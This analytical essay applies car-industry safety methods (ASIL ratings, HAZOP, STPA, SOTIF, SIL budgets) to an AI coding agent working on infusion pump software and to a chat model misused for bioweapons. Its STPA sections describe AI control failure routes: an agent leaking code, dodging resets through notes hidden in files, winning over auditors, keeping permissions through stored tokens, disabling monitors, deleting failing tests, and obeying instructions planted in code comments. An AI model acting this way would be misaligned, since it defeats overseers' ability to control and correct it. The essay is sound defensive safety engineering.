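The rule on internal safety mechanisms covers a model's filters and monitors for the same reason it covers the backup clutch in a steer-by-wire car, so an analyst has to rate controllability as if the model had no filters or monitors. If a hazard is rated S3 and E4, and nobody could stop it without a particular monitor, its controllability rating is C3, and engineers must build that monitor to ASIL D.

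The rule also affects how much credit people get. When the OpenAI monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user to a possible problem, and without that alert the user might never look. Reviewers in example A should therefore get credit only for the errors they would catch without alerts from the system they are reviewing, just as drivers get no credit for reacting to a warning light that is part of the item. A test with planted faults should run with those alerts switched off, preferably on a copy of the system that cannot harm anyone.

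Shinde and colleagues relax the rule slightly for self-driving cars, since a car with no driver would almost always be rated C3 if its backup system didn't count. They let the backup count towards controllability, but a company that uses it to lower the rating cannot normally use it again as one of the safety measures that meet the resulting level. An AI developer could do the same with a shutdown system. This would lower the required level, but the developer could not normally count the shutdown system as a safeguard in the rest of its safety case, which matters if the case depends on combining several safeguards.

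The company in example A could also buy a monitor from a different supplier and place it outside the item. But if the monitor and the agent run on the same model, they may miss the same problems.

### Rating the two examples

In example A, the company again makes infusion pump software, and the agent can change this software during 5% of its working time. Severity is S3 and exposure is E3. The controllability class depends on the hazardous event and on what the company can prove about its staff and customers.

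| Hazardous event | Who could prevent the harm | C | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a wrong dose calculation straight to pumps in use | Nobody, before the first patients get the wrong dose | C3 | C |
| An engineer must approve the change, but the company has never tested its reviewers | Unknown | C3 | C |
| An engineer must approve the change, and tests show that reviewers catch at least 90% of such faults unaided | The reviewer | C2 | B |
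| The change stops pumps from starting, and at least 99% of nurses would notice and use another pump in time | The nurse | C1 | A |

The second row follows ISO's usual practice of choosing the more cautious class when in doubt. This also gives the company a reason to run the test, because good results would lower the level from C to B. The company should not use one safeguard to lower two ratings. If it has claimed a lower exposure class because the agent needs approval before it can touch the pump code, the same approval cannot also lower the controllability class.

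Example B is C3 because the harmful step is over as soon as the attacker has read the answer, and halting the model afterwards cannot undo it. Outsiders still have a chance to prevent the attack. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA may refuse a suspicious order, or the police may receive a tip. To justify C2, an analyst would have to show that such measures stop at least 90% of attackers who have real help from a model, but there are too few cases to measure this. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case also judged the chance of recovery very low once someone has begun producing a biological weapon.

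Even solid evidence for a C2 rating might not change the ASIL. With exposure at E4, the cautious choice for deliberate misuse, moving from C3 to C2 lowers an S3 event from ASIL D to ASIL C. But an S7 event on the extended severity scale, with tens of thousands of deaths, stays at ASIL D even at C1.

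## Can the failures of a general-purpose model be listed in advance?

Analysts can rate only the hazardous events that somebody has thought of. Car makers list these events by stating what a system should do and then working through the ways it could do something else. This works for a steering sensor because its designers can say exactly what it should do. The developer of a general-purpose model needs another way to find hazards because nobody can say exactly what the model should do.

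### From functions to malfunctions

Under ISO 26262, a malfunction is a departure from "design intent" (quoted in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, 2018), so analysts start from a stated function and look for departures from it. They often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique from the chemical industry. Analysts there consider what would happen if each pipe had no flow, too much flow, or flow in the wrong direction. They call prompts such as "no" and "more" guidewords.

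For cars, *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) uses eight guidewords, including "unintended", "late" and "inverted". Some don't suit every function. For example, "more" doesn't apply to a function that is either on or off. The table applies four typical guidewords to three functions.

| Guideword | Brake for a pedestrian | Delete temporary files after a task | Respond helpfully to anything |
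|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The car does not brake | The coding agent leaves the files | The model refuses, which may be the right response |
| Unintended | The car brakes on an empty road | The agent deletes files in the middle of a task | Every request falls within the function, so nothing is clearly unintended |
| Too much | The car brakes so hard that another car hits it from behind | The agent deletes other files too | The model helps more than it should, but nobody has defined how much that is |
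| Too late | The car brakes after the impact | The agent deletes files that another program has begun to use | The answer is slow, which is rarely dangerous |

The first two functions give malfunctions that an engineer could test for. The third gives almost none, because a guideword describes a departure from correct behaviour, which "helpfully" does not define. An analyst could list "wrong answer" as a malfunction, but that would cover everything from getting a date wrong to recommending a lethal dose.

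The developer could split the function into smaller ones, such as translating text or explaining a medicine, but would then need a list of everything people use the model for. The Volpe analysts had 24 steering functions and seven guidewords, or 168 combinations, few enough to check by hand. Example A, the coding agent inside one software company, is closer to steering than to public chat, because the company can list what the agent may do.

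Even for cars, the search for hazards depends on the analysts' skill. ISO 26262 requires the search to be systematic, but *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) cites a complaint that the standard gives too little guidance on how to structure it.

### Error, misuse and unintended aims

Guidewords work best for errors, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong database because it misread its instructions. The result departs from what the designers wanted, even if they never wrote that down.

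In misuse, as in example B, the model may work exactly as built. The developer can still use guidewords by adding a second function, "refuse dangerous requests". The model can then fail by not refusing the attacker or by refusing a student unintentionally. But the developer has to define which requests are dangerous.

A model may also pursue aims that its developer did not intend. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that obeys commands only when they support its own goals or do not interfere with them. Applying "omitted" to a shutdown command correctly gives "the model does not stop", but the analyst would not learn from this that the model might stop in every test and refuse only when it mattered.

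Unintended aims also undermine the HARA rule that analysts studying one malfunction should assume every other sufficiently independent system is working. That assumption is reasonable for a broken sensor, which doesn't tend to break the brakes as well, but a model with aims of its own might disable a monitor before doing anything the monitor would catch.

Past incidents are mostly errors. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures in real applications of language models, attributes 76% of incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical flaws. Misinformation and fabrication made up more than a third of incidents. These shares are a poor guide to where the worst harm will come from, since a single success in example B could outweigh all the other incidents. The breakdown has no separate category for unintended aims. The collection dates from early 2025, so it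 is weak evidence about today's agents.

### Why methods for hardware fit badly

Some AI researchers have borrowed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each component could fail and trace the consequences. Khlaaf argues that this technique suits random hardware failures. A part may wear out, or radiation may disrupt it, and engineers can measure how often this happens across many similar parts. They know what each part is for, how long it usually lasts and how long it takes to repair.

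Software fails systematically, meaning that the cause lies in its design. In one of Khlaaf's examples, two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Nothing has worn out, and a fresh copy of the program would have the same flaw, so only a change to the design can remove it. Khlaaf concludes that counting failures as if they were random is not technically feasible for software and does not help engineers find the design flaws behind them.

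She considers machine learning harder still. Engineers can examine ordinary code to see what it will do, but a machine learning model's design determines only how it learns, not what it learns, so an analyst cannot work out its failures from the design. FMEA also concentrates on individual components, so it can miss failures caused by interactions between them.

A language model's tendency to fail comes from training, and every copy of the model shares it. Its behavior is random in the sense that the same prompt may get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and a developer can measure how often a given prompt fails. But if one copy gives a dangerous answer to some prompt, every other copy is likely to do so sooner or later, whereas when one light bulb burns out, the others in the box are probably fine.

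Khlaaf's objection is strong against borrowed failure rates but weaker against guidewords, which do not depend on rates. The Volpe team used a function-based version of FMEA without estimating any probabilities. Conventional methods also remain useful for the ordinary software around a model. Khlaaf mentions a case in which a numerical error in an AI system's code caused uncontrolled acceleration.

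### The car industry's answer to harm without malfunction

Car makers faced a similar gap when they began to rely on cameras and radar. A camera can work as designed and still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers such cases. In its terms, the camera's weakness is a functional insufficiency and the bright sky that exposes it is a triggering condition. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much. Developers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk instead of assigning ASILs, as Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*.

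SOTIF sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are safe. In example A, the four groups might look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The agent edits a test copy, as it has done in many trials | When told to make failing tests pass, the agent deletes the tests |
| Unknown | An untried kind of task that would go well | An untried kind of task in which the agent would damage customers' software |

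Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and long periods of driving. Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, so developers argue that the remaining risk is low because new dangerous scenarios now rarely turn up.

SOTIF therefore doesn't require a complete list of failures at the start, which makes it more promising for AI than guidewords alone. But it assumes a stated operational design domain, and the argument from rarity works only if future use resembles past use. A new model can invalidate that argument, because tasks the old model handled safely may no longer be safe. Deliberate abuse is outside the standard's scope. An attacker in example B is searching for unknown unsafe scenarios, so the developer cannot assume those scenarios will stay as rare as they were in testing.

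ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. It covers testing, monitoring in service, the safety argument and the whole life of a dataset, from deciding what it must contain to maintaining it. It also sets out properties an AI component should have, such as robustness. Scholz and colleagues describe a causal chain in which gaps in the training data make a model less robust, which leads to errors that may cause a hazard.

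One example is a neural network that replaces a physical sensor by estimating the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. Engineers can measure the network's error against the rotor's true angle and check that the training data cover the motor's range of speeds. The developer of a chat model meant to respond helpfully to anything has no true answer to measure errors against and no defined range of requests for the training data to cover.

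In *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*, Ramesh, a General Motors researcher giving personal views, notes that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both predate recent generative AI, and that the next version of ISO/PAS 8800 may include systems based on large language models. Ramesh suggests that developers could either make the user fully responsible or check each output as the model produces it. Making the user responsible relies on people catching errors, which they often fail to do. Checking each output suits code, which a company can test before using it, better than advice whose danger depends on who receives it.

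### Deviation classes

McDermid and colleagues suggest giving product engineers a list of the general ways in which models go wrong. They compare these to the physics of failure, in which a general process such as metal fatigue can cause particular failures in bridges or aircraft wings. They call the AI equivalents "GPAI deviation classes", where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI and "deviation" comes from HAZOP. Research on general-purpose models would supply the classes, and product engineers would then work out what each class could do in their product.

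Fabrication, part of the largest category in *RealHarm*, would be a natural class. In example A, it could mean that the agent invents a dosing constant for an infusion pump, or reports that it ran a test when it did not. Another class might be obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads. For example, the agent might open an outside code library containing a comment with instructions to send the company's code elsewhere. Each class leads to specific hazardous events the company can rate.

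This division of work is sensible because a model's developer can study how it tends to fail without knowing every use, and the software company can study the consequences without knowing how the model works inside. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case with a similar division, in which an argument about the general-purpose model supports an argument about the system around it. In one of its examples, an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis might unnecessarily suggest a blood-pressure-raising drug for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The AI's developer could list "wrong recommendation" in advance, but seeing why this one is dangerous takes clinical knowledge.

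The list of classes would cover only failures that researchers have studied, and a new model may fail in other ways. Broad classes can also hide important differences between failures. The approach suits errors better than misuse, since accurate help for an attacker is not a deviation in the model's output. McDermid and colleagues describe the approach as speculative and add that analysts cannot ignore other issues, such as the exfiltration of a model's weights.

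### Starting from the loss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not require analysts to define a malfunction. They begin with the outcomes they want to prevent, then examine how the people and machines in control could let them happen. It is the second method the Volpe team used on steering. Becker and colleagues give the example of a car with four-wheel steering whose controller turns the rear wheels in the opposite direction to the front ones when nobody has asked it to steer. The command is unsafe only because of the situation and may be valid at other times.

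*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a safety case that Korbak and colleagues sketched earlier that year. In their scenario, an AI company uses an agent for research on sensitive code but does not know whether it can trust the agent. The danger is that the agent sends the code outside the company.

The analysis has four stages. Mylius first listed six losses, including lost research productivity, and concentrated on one, lost intellectual property. He then took 18 hazards from an assumed threat model and chose one, the agent transmitting sensitive data to outsiders. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions, whether or not anything has malfunctioned. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, here that the agent must not transmit sensitive data to outsiders.

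In the second stage, he drew the control structure, a diagram of who can command or restrict whom and what information they get back. It included the agent, the AI monitors, the human auditor who inspects suspicious work, and the "blue team" that maintains the safeguards.

The third stage takes each command, or control action, and considers four ways it could be unsafe. These are the results for the blue team's power to shut down the deployment:

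| How the command could be unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The team does not shut down the agent when data leak |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The team shuts down the agent although nothing has leaked |
| Given at the wrong time | The team delays the shutdown after an attempted leak |
| Lasts for the wrong time | The team keeps the agent shut down long after dealing with the problem |

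The four questions resemble guidewords, but Mylius applied them to commands from any controller, including people. He only had to specify when a command would be dangerous and did not need to define a helpful response.

In the fourth stage, he looked for loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. For the delayed shutdown, he described a blue team that detects an attempted leak but lets the agent finish an important project under closer monitoring. The team is under commercial pressure, believes monitoring will be enough and lacks the authority to overrule the research leadership. The code leaks even though every person and program may be doing its job as the company designed it.

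### What STPA added to the original safety case

Mylius developed three more loss scenarios. In one, a bug leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, and nobody checks that the reset worked. In another, the agent gets around a successful reset by leaving itself notes in small changes to files it is allowed to edit. In the third, the agent gradually persuades the human auditor to trust its work, and the company has not rotated its auditors and has no second person checking their decisions.

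Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, but Mylius argues that a full safety case would be stronger if it addressed these causes explicitly. Some of the remedies take little effort, such as rotating auditors or giving the blue team written authority to stop the agent. A developer that tested only the model would be unlikely to discover the need for either.

OpenAI's slow response to the agent that got online in September 2026 supports the attention to shutdown, since it matches the delayed shutdown in the table. But the delay had a different cause, the failure of an automatic stop. An analyst using STPA would have looked at the right command, but would have fixed the wrong problem if they had considered only commercial pressure.

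The demonstration is limited evidence. Mylius followed four unsafe control actions and one of 18 hazards, in an invented deployment. He didn't compare his results with those of a team working on the same scenario without STPA, so it is unclear how much came from the method and how much from a careful analyst spending time on the problem. He says other systematic methods might find the same causes. He also took the hazards from an existing threat model, so STPA did not supply the list of hazards that a HARA needs at the start.

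He cites a trial at Google to answer the objection that STPA takes too much work. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. A full analysis of a frontier developer would be a much larger job, but the developer could start with the losses it most wants to avoid.

Example B also fits STPA better than it fits guidewords, because STPA does not require analysts to classify accurate advice as a malfunction. The loss is deaths from a biological weapon, and the unsafe control action is the model giving technical help when the user intends to build one. But the developer still cannot observe the user's intent, so listing the hazard does not make it easier to detect.

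### Applying STPA to example A

Suppose again that the company makes software for infusion pumps. The loss is a patient harmed by a wrong dose, and the hazard is that pumps in use calculate doses wrongly. The agent writes a change, an engineer approves it, and a release system sends it to the pumps. The table applies the four questions to the engineer's approval.

| How the approval could be unsafe | Example |
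|---|---|
| Not given | The engineer holds back an urgent repair to a known dosing fault |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The engineer approves a change that miscalculates doses |
| Given at the wrong time | The engineer approves the change before the agent has finished editing it |
| Lasts for the wrong time | An approval meant for one emergency repair also lets later changes through |

The third row leads to a useful loss scenario. The release system checks that an engineer has approved the task, but not which version of the code the engineer read. After the approval, the agent rewrites an untidy calculation and introduces an error. The agent was trying to be helpful, the engineer reviewed the code properly, and the release system worked as designed, so an analyst checking one function at a time might easily miss the problem.

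STPA does not rate severity, exposure or controllability, so the company still has to rate the event. If the agent can change pump software during 5% of its working time, the event is rated ASIL C, like the earlier case of a wrong dose that nobody catches. The company can then write an ASIL C requirement that the release system must send out only the exact version an engineer approved.

Here STPA comes before the rating, as it did in the Volpe study. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) uses the opposite order, with the hazardous events from a HARA as an input to STPA. That suits a car maker that already has a good list of malfunctions. The company in example A has no such list, so starting with STPA makes more sense.

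### Could a developer claim that its list is complete?

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard. STPA's four questions let analysts work through every command in turn, but only for the commands in their diagram and the losses they chose. Analysts also have to think of the circumstances that make each command unsafe, and there is no fixed list of those.

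Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a deployment much like example A, a coding agent inside a frontier AI company. They decided against HAZOP because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent, and against FMEA because it focuses on individual components. They identified six losses, eight hazards and seven control actions, from which they derived 22 unsafe control actions.

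Carlucci and colleagues' table includes the agent writing code after an engineer has told it to stop, but not the agent running a command after such an order, which could be at least as dangerous. They acknowledge that they covered only a subset of the unsafe control actions and call their results exploratory. An advantage of the method is that a reader can spot this omission as an empty cell and ask why it is empty, which a list from an unstructured workshop would not allow.

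The causes were harder to manage. A language model helped Carlucci and colleagues generate about 250 loss scenarios, and another instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types. In one type, shutdown works only if the agent cooperates. In another, a stored password or token lets an agent keep its permissions after an engineer has withdrawn them. The researchers warn that help from a language model can skew which scenarios analysts consider, and they expect different analysts to produce different diagrams and hazards from the same material.

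The team found further problems in the same deployment by using other methods. They examined how ordinary working habits could weaken the safeguards and found that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may simply confirm the explanation. In what AI companies publish about their governance, they found a named authority that could expand a deployment but none that could restrict it. Becker and colleagues similarly ran HAZOP and STPA separately on steering, because one method may find hazards that the other misses and agreement between them gives some reassurance. Using several methods is therefore worthwhile, but even full agreement would not prove that they had found every hazard.

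A developer can state which losses it considered, show the control structure and record an answer to all four questions for every command. Reviewers can then look for omissions, and the developer can redo the affected parts of the analysis when it changes the model or its permissions. Neither STPA nor deviation classes would support the claim that a general-purpose model has no dangerous failures beyond those listed.

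For some hazards, a safety case does not need a complete list of causes. If the agent in example A has no route to the internet, no error, hidden instruction or aim of its own can lead it to send code directly to an outsider. Similarly, a fixed upper limit on the pump's dose prevents any overdose above that limit, however the faulty code got there. The company still has to show that these barriers work, but it does not have to predict every cause of the failures they block. The developer in example B has no equally simple barrier, because the same answer may help both the attacker and a student.

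## What work would each integrity level require of an AI developer?

An ASIL matters because of the work it requires. A car maker that rates loss of steering as ASIL D has to use stricter development methods than it would at ASIL A, submit to a more independent review, and meet a limit on hardware failures. An AI developer would gain little from rating its hazards, even perfectly, if the ratings carried no such obligations.

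### What an ASIL obliges a car maker to do

For software, most of the obligations come in tables. Each table in ISO 26262 lists methods for one step of development and marks each of them, at each ASIL, as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neither recommended nor discouraged (o). Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce the table for handling errors:

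| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Graceful degradation means that the system keeps its most important functions when something fails. Parallel redundancy means that a second piece of software does the same job independently. A company can replace the listed "recommended" methods with others, but it has to explain why its choice meets the same requirement.

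The ASIL also determines who may assess the work. At ASIL C, the assessor must come from a different team and report to a different manager. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the department responsible for the work in management, resources and authority to release the product, but may still work for the same company.

For hardware, the standard requires the rate of random failures that could violate a safety goal to stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL C. It recommends the ASIL C limit at ASIL B and sets no target at ASIL A. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would mean one such failure about every 100 days.

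Engineers calculate these rates from the known failure rates of components. Software failures are systematic, so ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software and relies on the tables of methods instead. A trained model's flaws are also systematic, so its developer would depend on those tables.

### How many of the methods fit machine learning?

Salay and colleagues went through the 75 software methods in the 2011 edition of the standard. Of these, 34 apply to individual units of software and the rest to the architecture that connects them. The researchers assumed that engineers would program the architecture in the usual way and use machine learning only inside a unit, then sorted the unit-level methods into three groups:

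- Some work as they are. Engineers can test a model with inputs at the edge of the allowed range, or inject faults into a neural network by breaking links or changing its weights at random.
- Others need adapting. In a walk-through, colleagues go through a program together, but nobody can read a neural network that way.
- The rest make sense only for code. One rule forbids using the same variable name for different things, and a trained model has nothing that corresponds to variable names.

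About 40% of the methods (roughly 14 of the 34) fell into the last group. Many of the highly recommended methods carried over, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so the standard is least useful to machine learning developers for the most serious hazards.

Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should specify the purpose a method must serve instead of the method itself. For example, the rule on variable names exists to make code clearer, so the standard could ask for any accepted technique that increases clarity. A developer could then offer research on a model's internal workings as a substitute for reading code. But somebody would have to judge whether that research gives as much insight as reading code does, and it is hard to see how they could claim that it does for a frontier model today.

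The assumption about architecture causes a bigger problem. Salay and colleagues advise against "end-to-end" learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network has no stable parts to examine, because training on slightly different data can rearrange any structure engineers have found. A frontier model is also one large network trained as a whole, so the architectural methods can help with the software around the model but not with the model.

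Salay and colleagues also accept that nobody can write a complete specification for some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, so they would ask for a partial one. For example, if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, the car can discard any taller detection. The company in example A, whose coding agent works on infusion pump software, could similarly check every change against a few fixed rules, such as a minimum time between two doses.

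That company has another advantage, because its agent produces ordinary code. All 75 methods apply to the pump software, whoever wrote it, so the company can assign the ASIL to the code and treat the agent as a development tool. Under ISO 26262, a tool is assessed on whether it could introduce an error and how likely later steps are to catch it. If they are very likely to catch it, the tool does not need to be qualified. The argument becomes much weaker if the agent also writes the tests meant to catch its errors.

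Nothing similar helps with example B, the public chat model misused by someone seeking a biological weapon, because the model gives advice, not code.

### Giving the model a share of the failure budget

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) starts from IEC 61508, a general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. The standard has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest), and limits the probability of dangerous failure at each.

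Braband and Schäbe treat the AI as a black box when choosing the safety integrity level (SIL). The level depends on what happens if the control system does the wrong thing. A nursing robot that gives out medicine would surely need a SIL. An assistance system would normally not need one if a human can always override it. This exemption is generous, because people often miss an AI's mistakes.

To assess the system, engineers do have to look inside the box. Braband and Schäbe regard a machine learning model as a very complicated version of fitting a line to data. Its errors are then partly random, and they count those errors against the standard's allowance for random failures. An assessor would take these steps:

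1. Analyse the model, including whether this type of model suits the problem, whether the training data represent real use and whether the system can detect unusual inputs.
2. Reserve part of the budget for dangerous random failures for the AI.
3. Assess the system in the normal way, as one that contains a complicated mathematical model.

IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe argue that this entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running control system, and that it does not rule out AI as a planned part of the system if the AI's behaviour is statistically predictable.

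They illustrate the budget with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. Calling a left object "right" is dangerous. SIL 1 allows a failure probability of 0.1 each time the system has to act, and they give half of this to the hardware and half to the AI. The AI's half must cover

α + 2γ = 0.05,

where α is the probability of a dangerous misclassification and γ allows for errors in what the system has learned about the two groups. One solution is α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

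At SIL 4 the limit is 0.0001, so the same split gives α = 0.000025. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the boundary between left and right must lie about 4.1 standard deviations from the average left object, compared with about 2 at SIL 1. Moving the boundary by those two standard deviations would be enough to get from the lowest level to the highest, but only if the distribution stays normal far out in the tail, where there are hardly any data. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known, and nobody has a comparable model of what people will ask a chatbot.

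The method also needs a failure probability that does not depend on who is using the system. In example A, the engineers are not trying to make the agent fail, so an average over their tasks is a meaningful estimate. In example B, the same model might give a dangerous answer to one ordinary prompt in a million, but to nearly every prompt from someone who has found a wording that elicits such answers. Either rate could go into the budget, but their average would not be accurate for either kind of user.

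### Raising the level for harder tasks

Diemert, Millet, Groves and Joyce (2023) proposed a different adjustment in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*. They keep the conventional SIL but combine it with a measure of how complex the AI's task is:

1. Divide the system's function into conventional parts and AI parts.
2. Assign a SIL to the AI part from the risk, as for any other component.
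3. Judge the complexity of its input, which they call entropy, and of its output, which they call non-determinism.
4. Combine these judgements with the SIL to get an "AI-SIL", and use it to select methods for development and verification.

Taking complexity into account is sensible because two components can carry the same risk and still differ greatly in how hard they are to check. A network that estimates a motor's angle from a few electrical readings is far easier to test than one that interprets a busy street. The proposal assumes that engineers can separate the AI's task from everything else, that complexity is a good guide to the work required, and that suitable methods exist for each AI-SIL.

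A public chat model accepts any text and can produce any text, so it would presumably be at the top of both complexity scales. Every competing model would be there too, so the AI-SIL would not distinguish between them. The adjustment is more useful in example A, where an agent that only updates version numbers in a configuration file has a simpler task than one that can rewrite the dosing calculation. The company would therefore have a reason to keep the agent's task narrow.

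The last step needs a table of methods. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report from the ExamAI project, sketches how a standard could provide one. The standard would set out development steps for a particular kind of AI, with measures graded by SIL. The measures for each SIL should be as effective for AI as the traditional ones are for programmed software. The report expresses doubt that this is achievable in practice, noting that a SIL 4 function may fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands.

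ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's guidance on AI components, does not specify the work required at each integrity level. The slides *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) quote its statement that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The guidance instead calls for an assurance argument specific to each project. Three of the four people behind the AI-SIL proposal wrote the slides, and they recommend ISO/PAS 8800 to other industries as an interim measure. An integrity level could still determine how strong the argument must be, but the developer would then have to choose its own methods.

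### How long would a developer have to test?

A developer that cannot rely on a list of methods might try to measure the failure rate directly. If dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the developer needs enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%, which means λ*T* = ln 20, or about 3.

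For a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, that takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours, or one machine running continuously for 34,000 years. Braband and Schäbe give the same figure for SIL 4 and say such totals are hard to reach in practice. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

The next table compares example A with a large chat service. It assumes that the coding agent does 2,000 six-minute tasks a day, or 200 hours of work, and that the service always has a million copies of its model running.

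| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for example A | Time for the chat service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 4 years | 18 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 41 years | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 410 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4,100 years | 12.5 days |

So the company in example A could not show even the weakest of these rates before it replaced the agent with a newer one. The chat service collects enough hours for the strictest rate in under two weeks, which no railway or car maker could do in testing, but most of those hours provide very little evidence.

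To count operating hours as evidence of safety, the provider has to know that no dangerous failure occurred during them, and an attacker who gets a useful answer will not report it. The hours also have to be independent evidence. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so a million copies answering similar questions for a day are largely repeating one test.

Above all, the calculation is valid only if future use resembles the test. The developer must restart testing for each new version of the model, unless they can show that the change does not matter. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues that developers also need to test performance on inputs unlike the training data, where models can fail unexpectedly. Such tests help more against accidents than against the attacker in example B.

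Railway engineers face the same gap with much simpler AI. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, reports that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80% to 99%, which falls short of what SILs require. Accuracy is measured per decision and SIL failure limits are per hour, so any comparison is rough. A model that made one decision an hour with 99% accuracy would make 10⁻² errors per hour, a million times the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸. Not every error is dangerous, so the true gap would be smaller. According to the paper, railways do not currently use AI where lives depend on it, such as for detecting obstacles on the track.

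### Keeping the AI out of the safety function

Braband and Schäbe see only two ways to avoid this burden. Either the AI's mistakes have no critical consequences, or a simpler conventional system with the necessary SIL checks every dangerous decision and blocks the bad ones.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design in which the AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation better, while an independent emergency shutdown system built on conventional logic protects the plant. The design uses a scale of six "usage levels", which range from A1, where the AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, where the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it. This design is at level D, and existing methods are sufficient for it because the shutdown system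 still works even if the AI's prediction is completely wrong.

In example A, a conventional dose limiter in the pump could play the same role, but example B has no equivalent barrier. Engineers could assign the high integrity level to the limiter and develop it with the standard's ordinary methods. The limiter would stop an overdose but not an underdose, so the company would need another check for that hazard.

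### The levels that frontier developers use now

The largest AI developers already have their own levels, which Feakins and colleagues see as a potential counterpart to integrity levels. The table compares the companies' policies with the car standard.

| Scheme | What triggers a level | What the level requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | The severity, exposure and controllability of a hazardous event | Graded development methods, plus hardware failure targets at higher levels | An assessor who must be more independent at higher levels |
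| Anthropic | A model's capabilities, such as giving people with basic technical training real help with a biological weapon | Protection against misuse and against theft of the model | The company, with outside review in some cases |
| Google DeepMind | A model's capabilities, which the company tests for regularly | Security measures, and a safety case before release | The company's own governance bodies |
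| OpenAI | A model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | At "High", sufficient safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | An internal advisory group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders |

All three companies set the level based on a model's capabilities, so a capability level works roughly like an ASIL with exposure and controllability fixed at their worst classes. A developer therefore cannot lower the level by restricting who can use the model.

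This is reasonable because the developer can test capabilities before release but cannot know how people will use the model afterwards, and a thief who copied the model would ignore any limits on its use. Exposure is hard to rate in example B, so a capability trigger may well be the better choice there.

It works badly for example A. A wrong dose calculation might kill several patients, which is far below the thresholds for severe harm in these policies, so no level applies. The automotive method rates the same event ASIL C. The model behind the agent may have strict safeguards against biological misuse, but those don't make the pumps safer.

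An ASIL prescribes development methods, whereas AI developers' own levels mostly require a result, such as safeguards that reduce the risk enough, and let the company decide how to achieve it. That freedom is useful while nobody knows the best methods, but two companies at equivalent levels may do very different amounts of work.

Each AI developer can also rewrite its own levels, whereas a car maker can't change ISO 26262 to meet a deadline. Anthropic, for example, revised its policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Feakins and colleagues note that integrity levels are usually based on industry standards, while AI developers set theirs under voluntary commitments. They suggest creating standards for the individual hazards within each level. The current levels are closer to conditions for releasing a model than to integrity levels, so this suggestion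 is better read as a plan than as a description of current practice.

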